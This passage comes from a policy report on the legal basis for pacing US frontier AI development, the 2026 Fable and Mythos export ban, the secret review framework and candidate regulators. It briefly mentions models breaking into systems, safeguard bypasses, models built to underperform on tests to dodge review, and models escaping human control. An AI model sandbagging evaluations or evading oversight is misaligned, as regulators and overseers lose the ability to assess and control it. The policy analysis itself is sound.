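The penalties would also be weak. The maximum for wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and only the prison term would worry a frontier developer's executives.

A cap under Title I would also depend on Congress renewing the act on time. The act lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again in the autumn of 2025. Its most recent full extension ended on 30 September 2026. A stopgap bill published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension, and the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September. The neighbouring provisions run to 11 December, so most of the act probably expires then unless Congress acts again. A House bill would extend the act for five years but allow Title I only in a declared emergency. A House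 committee approved the bill 41 to 0, which does not suggest much support for wider use.

### Export controls

Under the Commerce Department's export rules, showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Commerce can add items to its control list, and it can send a company a letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular transaction. It sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022 to stop sales of certain chips to China and Russia. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a similar letter in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers.

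These rules supply two items from the inventory, a fast stop order and a way to revise thresholds without waiting for Congress. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just within the 2022 limits. About a year later, Commerce banned the new chips and waived the usual 30-day delay before a rule takes effect.

But export rules control who receives a technology, while a cap controls how fast a company develops it. A developer that trains a model in Texas and lets only American staff use it has exported nothing. Commerce could require licences for foreign researchers who work with an unreleased model. This would slow research, since frontier developers employ many of them, but the company could respond by moving Americans onto the project. An age limit on research models has to cover everyone in the laboratory, so export rules would be a poor substitute.

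Another gap is that the rules generally exempt software anyone can obtain without restriction, so a developer can escape them by releasing a model openly. Commerce could try to require a licence before publication, but that would raise free-speech objections.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency. On paper, these powers cover the information demands and stop orders that an official pacing AI development would want. But they apply only to transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat behind the emergency must come mainly from outside the United States.

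A government lawyer could find a foreign interest in most frontier developers because they have foreign investors and customers. Showing that the threat comes from abroad would be harder. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company testing them for its own purposes. The government could point to Chinese theft of American models, but the obvious response to theft is better security, and it is hard to see why theft would justify limiting an American company's own research.

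The Court's tariff ruling did not change most of this. The justices said they were not defining the full extent of the president's power to regulate imports under IEEPA, and noted that presidents had regularly used the act for other purposes, such as blocking diamond imports from rebels in Sierra Leone. They objected to tariffs because a tariff is a tax, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. One of the pacing proposals, felipecalerof's progressive tax on research compute, would therefore need an act of Congress.

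The ruling also shows why emergency law is a poor basis for a lasting regime. Chief Justice Roberts observed that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress can end one only by passing a law, which in practice takes enough votes to override a veto. An emergency cap could stay in force after the reasons for it had passed, or end when a new president revoked it.

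IEEPA is better suited to the peripheral parts of a pacing regime. In January 2024 Commerce proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers whose purchases might let them train a powerful model. LawAI suggests that the president could also require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Even that power is uncertain, because the act exempts "informational materials" and it is unclear whether model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, qualify.

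Another emergency law, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, seems closer to a power to shut systems down. It lets the president close or take over devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Lawyers could argue that this covers most servers. No president has used it, and LawAI doubts one will use it for AI.

### Federal contracts and consumer protection

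Government contracts could require almost anything in the inventory. A contract could require a company to report its compute, admit auditors, comply with a set percentage, and stop developing a model that failed a test. The president can set such terms if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, which is the purpose of the Procurement Act. The president has more difficulty setting conditions on grants because the Constitution gives Congress the power to attach conditions to spending.

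A company can avoid the conditions by refusing the money. LawAI proposes closing this gap by forbidding federal contractors to do business with companies that break the conditions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all federal contractors, so this could be a serious threat to a developer that depends on them for computing power. LawAI called the idea novel and aggressive but expected it to survive in court, which seems optimistic. Three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors, which relied on the same act, and a rule on how fast AI may improve has even less to do with efficient purchasing.

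The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can help mainly by gathering information. Section 6(b) of its founding act allows it to demand confidential business records for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It could use this power to learn how developers divide their compute.

The FTC's enforcement power is narrower. Under section 5, it can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to injure consumers substantially, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. The FTC has used this test to win settlements that required companies with poor data security to accept outside audits, and in some cases required companies to delete models built on illegally collected data. It could try to win similar settlements from a developer that carelessly released a dangerous model. But a case against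 one company cannot set a percentage for the whole industry, and research on an unreleased model has no obvious consumer victim. Since *Loper Bright*, the FTC also could not count on judges to accept a broader reading of "unfair".

### Could the government order pacing today?

The AI Futures Project writes that the government could require companies to pace AI development "today with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". Its proposal does not name a statute that would permit this, and the group concedes that some of its ideas, including an agency able to compel audits, may require Congress to act. The reader who cited the tariff ruling replied that no law lets anyone do this, though much of the disagreement is over what "could" means.

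The AI Futures Project has a good case, at least for a temporary pause, if it means that an order would probably have some effect. The president could sign one within days, citing the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and officials could use cloud records to check compliance with its main requirement. Another reader pointed out that the government had already stopped companies from releasing models in 2026 without a specific law. Courts act only when someone sues, and Anthropic and OpenAI might obey instead, since Amodei and Altman have asked for pacing.

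One unwilling developer could undermine this by persuading a judge to exempt it alone, because its competitors would again fall behind by obeying. The pause would also be the hardest of the four caps to defend, because the government would be ordering companies to stop using chips it did not need for its own use.

Both sides are partly right about compute minimums. The government could buy safety research with a priority contract, and it could probably demand the records, but it has no good legal basis for reserving most of a company's chips for private customers.

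The critics are right that existing law does not provide for an age limit or a risk cap. No statute lets an official decide which models a company's own staff may use for research, or forbid work because a panel of assessors judges the risk too high. Both would also need inspectors with continuous access. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks, but readers of the AI Futures Project's proposal noted that METR has employee-level access at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it, and that the companies in METR's risk report could redact findings and withdraw.

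Existing law goes furthest on voluntary pacing. Section 708 of the DPA lets companies make agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over actions taken under them. LawAI lists an agreed pace for increases in training runs among the possible uses. The antitrust defence could remove much of the legal difficulty that Amodei says stops companies from coordinating. Section 708 is also outside the DPA's expiry clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so it would continue even if Title I lapsed.

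In principle, companies could use section 708 to agree on any of the four caps, including the two that the government has no power to impose. Reaching an agreement would take longer than the AI Futures Project's "little setup time" implies. When Trump used the same section in 2026 to let munitions makers work together, the preparation took nine months, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. A company that disliked a cap could decline to sign.

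## Judging a regime run without a statute: American model reviews since June 2026

Between June and August 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, persuaded OpenAI to delay another, and set up a review of new models under rules that it keeps secret. It did this without settling these legal questions and without a law passed by Congress for the purpose. This is the closest the United States has come to holding back frontier AI. Although it wasn't pacing, it gives some idea of how officials would behave if they tried to pace AI development without a statute.

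### The voluntary order

According to The Next Web, a draft order from May would have imposed a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May out of concern that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which makes the review voluntary and limits it to 30 days.

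The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development will count. If it does, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early.

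The 30 days come before release to these partners, not to the public. J. Benton Heath points out in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026) that the order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners' privileged access lasts. A company and the government could agree never to release a model more widely.

The order cites no particular statute. Under one clause, it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance, and under another, it gives no one rights they can enforce in court. Heath thinks Trump could not have made the review compulsory without legislation, and that the courts would have immediately blocked an attempt.

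### Nineteen days without Fable

Ten days later the government compelled a developer anyway, under a different law. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models, launched days earlier. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Willison, who was sending Fable a test message every minute that evening, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

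The government's reasons came out piecemeal. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. Officials later blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the stronger model's hacking abilities. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, another reason was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Either would be a good reason to act fast. A public model that helps anyone hack could do a lot of damage in the months it takes to write an ordinary rule.

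Anthropic disputed the first reason. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other companies' public models could also find. In the law firm Steptoe's slightly worse account, the model also showed how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but officials published neither the demonstration nor a standard, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

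The legal basis for the ban was a letter like the one Commerce sent Nvidia in 2022. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two reasons to doubt that the law authorizes the ban. First, the regulation Commerce cited covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered foreigners from everywhere. Second, using a model may not be an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the rule applies only when a company releases the technology itself, and a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code.

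Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned about this. But export rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program without a licence, even though an engineer could laboriously work back from it to the source code. The possibility of distillation does not seem to deserve more weight than the possibility of such reverse engineering.

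No court settled whether the controls were lawful. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a judge little to decide. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies, so a challenger mostly has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

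Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. More than 100 US institutions regained access, but the public still had neither model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

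Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. Commerce's AI lab had tested Fable's new safety filter. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. A company can't check a model against that standard before releasing it.

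In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The Substack essay *Fables* takes this as evidence that officials were not simply targeting Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. This is reasonable evidence, but OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received a ban. Soon after the ban, Alan Rozenshtein noted in Lawfare reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

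### Rules that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews by early August. On 4 August they briefed a handful of invited companies and said they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why. Some in the industry worried that uninvited companies would avoid the reviews because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. Most open-source developers were not invited, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

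The government has a case for some secrecy. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train a model to do badly on it to avoid review. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but not the definition of a covered model or the criteria that reviewers apply.

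People outside the process have learned very little about it. In June, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of the framework. In September it received 132 pages with almost everything of interest blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

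Companies are still using the process. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the review "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place. Outsiders cannot count how many models officials have reviewed or delayed.

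### The accord and the task force

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, concerns the companies' own controls. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation that still leaves questions open.

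On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no statement of its powers and no sign that it would enforce the accord. The task force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), so its report is due in the first half of February 2027. As it started work, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

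In an interview summarised in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, Clayton explained the administration's reasoning. He said that falling behind in AI would itself endanger the country, and that oversight should develop through discussion, as it did in finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked out risk models with the industry. But Congress gave financial regulators the power to inspect and fine the banks they hold these discussions with, and Clayton's group has no such powers over AI companies.

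At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments are the only part of this regime that extends to training. An auditor who can watch a training run could also supply some of the information that a cap requires. But each company will hire its own auditor, and none has promised to slow down if the auditor finds something alarming.

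### Whether this amounts to licensing

The authority behind each decision was different, and so was the amount of choice the companies had.

| Decision | Who made it | Legal basis | Test | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models count as covered | NSA director, after consulting other officials | Executive order; no statute cited | Classified hacking benchmark | None in the order |
| Ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export controls, a doubtful fit | No published test | Only a difficult lawsuit |
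| Return of the two models | Commerce Secretary | Export controls | "Appropriate safeguards", in Lutnick's words | None evident; Anthropic negotiated |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None; OpenAI agreed | No published test | None; OpenAI could in theory refuse |
| Controls under the accord | The companies | None; voluntary | Standards the companies are still writing | Not applicable |

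*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the June episode makes that description plausible. Under a licensing system, a company needs an official's consent to sell its product, and the official can attach conditions or withdraw consent later. Anthropic could not sell Fable until Lutnick agreed. It accepted conditions, including one on future launches, and Lutnick warned when he granted partial clearance that the terms could change. OpenAI waited because officials asked it to, about two weeks after they had shown they could keep a competitor from selling its product.

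Applicants for an ordinary licence know whether they need one, but Conner notes that the public still does not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

There is a reasonable objection to calling this licensing. The 30-day review is voluntary, and no company is publicly known to have suffered for skipping it. The ban on Fable relied on export rules that predate Trump's order. The case for calling it licensing therefore depends mostly on one ban and one request. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* calls it an "ad hoc licensing regime", which seems closer to the truth. Anthropic and OpenAI plainly needed the government's consent in June, but it is unclear whether a smaller developer needs it today, and that uncertainty is itself a problem.

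Heath is more interested in who gains from the arrangement. Political scientists use "chokepoint" for a place in a network that everyone has to pass through, so whoever controls it can decide who gets access. Heath argues that the second Trump administration governs by controlling chokepoints, where it can reward allies, punish opponents and set rules without the usual procedures. The most capable AI models are one such chokepoint. Large companies may welcome the arrangement, because the government's approval makes them look responsible and the secret process keeps smaller competitors out. Heath compares it to the administration's offer to give universities privileged access to federal funding if they accepted new obligations.

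Heath published this analysis before the ban on Fable, so the events of June are a fair test of it. They support Heath's argument about discretion. For several days, more than 100 institutions had one of the world's strongest models while everyone else was locked out, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those institutions. Heath's argument that large companies benefit looks weaker. Anthropic is the kind of insider that Heath expected to gain, but it lost its best products for 19 days. Heath also feared that the models might stay with the trusted partners indefinitely, which did not happen.

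### The test of governance against discretion

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release, as governments have long done with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. She asks whether officials are running a governance process, with published thresholds, time limits, clear outcomes and accountability, or keeping the decision to themselves. Without those features, companies have to rely on their relationships with officials and often on politics.

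**Published thresholds.** De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. No outsider can do that under a secret framework. Anthropic worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards, yet still lost the model within days. De Mooy's solution comes from existing export rules, under which the government publishes a simple trigger, such as the length of an encryption key, but keeps its assessment methods classified. For AI, the trigger could be training compute or a list of dangerous abilities. De Mooy treats any such number as a way to identify which models officials should examine, not as a measure of danger.

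**Bounded timelines.** The order sets a 30-day limit, but when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, outsiders did not know when the period had started, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when it ended. The ban on Fable had no end date. Both restrictions ended in less than three weeks, but the ban ended through bargaining rather than under a rule. Rozenshtein's explanation for the government's haste is that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

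De Mooy would let a company release its model when the review period runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This default makes sense for a product that is probably safe. It fits a pacing body less well, because by missing a deadline an understaffed office could approve a model that might escape human control. A law could reverse the default for the most dangerous models. It would then need a firm limit on review extensions, or an official could stop a company indefinitely by doing nothing.

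De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials used three of these outcomes. They restricted both Anthropic models under a named law, then allowed a limited deployment of Mythos, then let both models back with conditions. But they gave no written explanation tied to a published standard. The public learned the conditions of Fable's return largely because Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, as DW reported.

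The regime does worst on accountability. De Mooy asks for written reasons, an appeal to a different government authority, and prompt public notice when a review leads to a restriction. De Mooy also wants yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed and how long they took, and a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general when the reports don't appear. As far as outsiders can tell, the government provides none of these, and CAISI's silence removed a source of public information that existed before the order. Most of the accountability came from outside government. Bloomberg published the Commerce letter four days after Anthropic received it, and Legion Legaltech went to court.

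The lack of a statute explains only part of this record. Without one, Trump could not have given companies a right of appeal that would bind a later president. But he could have published a threshold, set a deadline and required written reasons in the order that set up the review. Export officials also do not need Congress's permission to explain a ban, so the secrecy was a choice. A statute could produce the same secrecy if it gave a pacing body its powers without requiring it to publish its rules.

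### What the reviews mean for pacing

Reviewing models before release does not limit automated AI R&D, and neither would Musk's suggestion of withholding new capabilities from the public. The order's test also measures only hacking, so the NSA would have no reason to designate a model that made AI research several times faster but was mediocre at hacking.

The June episode affected research only through the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees. Withdrawing a model might speed up research, because Anthropic decides how to divide its chips between customers and research. When customers lose a popular model, some of the chips that served them become available for experiments. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this in June, but officials who want to slow AI development should not assume that blocking a release will do so.

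The government's new ability to test models may be more useful. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as scaffolding for a mandatory regime, because officials could use it to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A pacing body would need people who can run such tests. It would also need a similar test for automated AI R&D, and records of how companies use their compute, which the order does not cover.

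The more striking lesson is how quickly events moved. Trump rejected a mandatory review on 21 May because it might slow American AI down. Twenty-two days later, Commerce took two of the most capable models in the world off the market in one evening. People who want pacing can take some encouragement from this, since officials could evidently issue something like a stop order at once. It should also worry them, because officials acted without a hearing or a published test, and whoever held the office next would have the same tool.

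The ban worked partly because Anthropic, which received the letter, obeyed it despite objecting. Even in its protest, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Commerce therefore had to defend its position for only 19 days, but a cap would have to survive in court for months or years.

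## Choosing who should hold the powers

In 2026, power over frontier models went to the offices that already had relevant legal authority or staff. The Commerce Department had export controls, so it could ban Fable. The NSA had people who could write a hacking test, so its director decides which models officials review. Congress could choose more deliberately. It could give the job to an existing civilian agency, most obviously CAISI in Commerce, to a security agency, or to a new regulator. It could also rely on private organisations, either verifiers that the government licenses or a standards body that the developers set up. Bills already exist for several of these options.

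Every candidate for the pacing body does badly on at least one requirement. The body needs enough expertise to notice when a company disguises research as serving customers, and it has to act within weeks. It needs enough legal independence to give a president or a developer an unwelcome answer. It must keep dangerous details secret while explaining its decisions in public. It will also struggle to hold the industry back if it is responsible for helping the industry grow.

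### Commerce and CAISI

IFP makes the fullest case for Commerce. It wants CAISI to be the government's hub for AI expertise and future executive orders to confirm that Commerce leads on frontier AI. CAISI would supply tests and analysis to the agencies that handle particular dangers, such as the Treasury for risks to banks. Commerce also employs other people a pacing body would need. Its CHIPS Program Office has the government's leading semiconductor experts, who could help auditors count a company's chips, and another of its bureaus runs export controls.

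CAISI is poorly funded and has no permanent director. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story that HeadTopics reposted as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now filling in. Officials have renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the proposals for its future use the old name.

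More money would fix some of this, but it would not make CAISI independent. Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Some people defend the arrangement because being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and funding. IFP also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official, but advising the White House is different from taking its instructions. No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary can change its mission without a vote in Congress.

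IFP wants CAISI to advise and plan, but enforcing a cap would require it to punish companies that exceed it. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards. Companies can talk frankly to CAISI's scientists partly because the scientists can't fine them. If the same people could issue stop orders, companies would probably share less and bring lawyers to meetings.

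Commerce also exists to help American business. In July 2025 Trump ordered it to run a programme promoting exports of American AI. A commerce secretary in charge of a cap would be promoting the industry's exports while deciding how much to slow it down at home. The ban on Fable shows that Commerce can restrain a developer, but not that it would keep doing so for a year.

### Two regulators that also promote

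The US Atomic Energy Commission is a well-known example of this conflict. In 1954, Congress told it both to encourage private nuclear power and to license the plants. Two years later, its safety advisers reported that they did not have enough evidence that a new type of reactor would be safe at its planned site near Detroit. The commissioners approved construction anyway and at first kept the report confidential. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

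The Atomic Energy Commission separated its regulatory staff from the rest in 1961, but the same five commissioners still ran both sides. In the early 1970s, some of its scientists publicly doubted its rules for emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Separating CAISI from the export promoters within the Commerce Department would have the same weakness as the 1961 reform, because the commerce secretary would still oversee both.

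Separation also has a drawback. People blame a safety regulator for accidents but rarely credit it for the plants that companies build, so it has an incentive to be slow. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. A body whose only job was to pace AI would have a similar incentive to leave a cap in place too long.

The European Union has combined the two jobs again. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office in 2024 inside its digital policy department. The office supports European AI research and industry and enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, test their models or appoint outside experts to do so, and require the developers to reduce serious risks. It can make them restrict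 a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts.

This is more than any US agency can do to a frontier developer under a law written for AI. But the Act grew out of product regulation and gives the Commission no explicit power to stop a training run. Four months is also too short to tell how firmly the office will use its powers. Because the office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade, the Commission can easily offer weaker enforcement in exchange for trade concessions. In November 2025, Lutnick linked lower US steel tariffs to softer European digital rules. Such a deal would be harder to make if a separate agency enforced the Act.

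### The NSA

The NSA's advantage is that it understands hacking, the danger that has worried officials most. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee in June that the NSA's head had described Anthropic's Mythos breaking into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Francis Fukuyama, who quotes the remark in *Persuasion*, notes that experts later added caveats. Even so, few civilian offices could run such a test or protect the results. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body that saw every developer's unreleased models would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

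The NSA also wants access to "all" AI models, its deputy director said in August, without naming the companies taking part in the government's tests (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Enforcing a cap takes different skills, such as telling AI research from a laboratory's other work. The NSA's legal job is to spy on foreigners and protect government systems, and Congress restricted its surveillance of Americans in 1978 after a series of scandals. Putting its staff inside American laboratories to read Americans' work would worry many people who would otherwise support pacing. Foreign customers might also stop buying models from companies that host NSA staff.

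Independence is weak here too. Trump fired the NSA's director in April 2025 without a public explanation. The Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence leads, reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments frame model safety as a security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this framing overshadows privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

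The NSA's conflict of interest is different from Commerce's. The NSA breaks into foreign computers, so a model that is dangerous in public hands is useful to it. That gives the agency a reason to keep such a model off the market, but also a reason to want the developer to build a better one. Wanting a better model would be a problem under a pacing regime.

IFP would have the NSA play a supporting role by helping developers secure their systems and giving CAISI data on how well AI performs in the NSA's own code-breaking work. Nguyen and colleagues would have one group write the tests and a separate, small group with security clearances use secret intelligence to improve them. They would also settle in advance which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

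### A dedicated regulator

Fukuyama suspects that AI needs its own regulator because it differs so much from the rest of the economy. He cites trucking, which Congress put under the Interstate Commerce Commission, a body designed for railways. He thinks this was a mistake because the economics of trucks and trains are so different, and notes that aviation later got agencies of its own. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, took a similar view in the podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), where he argued that existing agencies lack the culture, structure and staff to regulate AI.

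New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does roughly what Fukuyama warns against by putting an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office will assess large frontier developers and publish yearly reports, and the developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Under an earlier version of the bill, developers would have sent the incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

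New York's choice is defensible. The department's examiners are used to confidential records and hostile companies, and the department took on another unfamiliar industry when it began licensing cryptocurrency firms in 2015. But the office has no power to limit development, and it will start with little information about automated AI R&D. According to IFP, the act would not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident.

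*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated R&D that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only for those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Amodei has since called for government power over training and internal use as well. The aircraft comparison supports this extension, because a manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to test-fly a new aircraft.

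The FAA is a poor model for speed, though, since certifying a new type of airliner can take five to nine years. Founding an agency also takes time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later with many staff from existing regulators. If Congress founded an agency at the start of the AI Futures Project's 18-month danger period and it took as long to open, it would miss most of that period.

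Congress could give a new regulator a board with staggered terms, its own budget and no duty to promote the industry. The courts would decide how freely the president could dismiss board members, and they have become less willing to protect such officials. Fukuyama warns that the US government has too little expertise of its own and usually relies on private contractors, which in AI could let a few large companies capture the regulator.

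### Licensed verifiers

Amodei's alternative to an agency is a "regulatory markets" approach, in which private organisations do the testing. The government sets the standard, licenses and inspects these verifiers, and withdraws the licences of bad ones. Each developer is checked by a licensed verifier. The government would still have to issue the stop orders, because a verifier could only report what it found.

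Supporters of licensed verifiers hope these verifiers would be able to pay private-sector salaries and make decisions quickly while remaining under public control. A president would also find it harder to pressure a dozen competing verifiers than one agency head, though an administration could still threaten to revoke their licences.

The larger danger is that a developer would hire the most lenient verifier. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest comparison. If a company under a risk cap could choose between an assessor who put it below the limit and one who put it above, it would choose the first.

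*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggests a remedy. It reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The result should carry over fairly well to compute minimums, where a verifier counts chips and contracts, but less well to a risk cap, because nobody can check a takeover probability by measuring it again.

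The FAA, Amodei's other model, shows the risk of delegating too much. It lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and Boeing's staff did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The FAA did not fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. A regulator that relies on verifiers needs enough experts of its own to know when a report is wrong.

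### The developers' own standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The AI industry would provide most of the new body's funding. The body would write benchmarks, and any model scoring above a threshold would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of selling in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if necessary.

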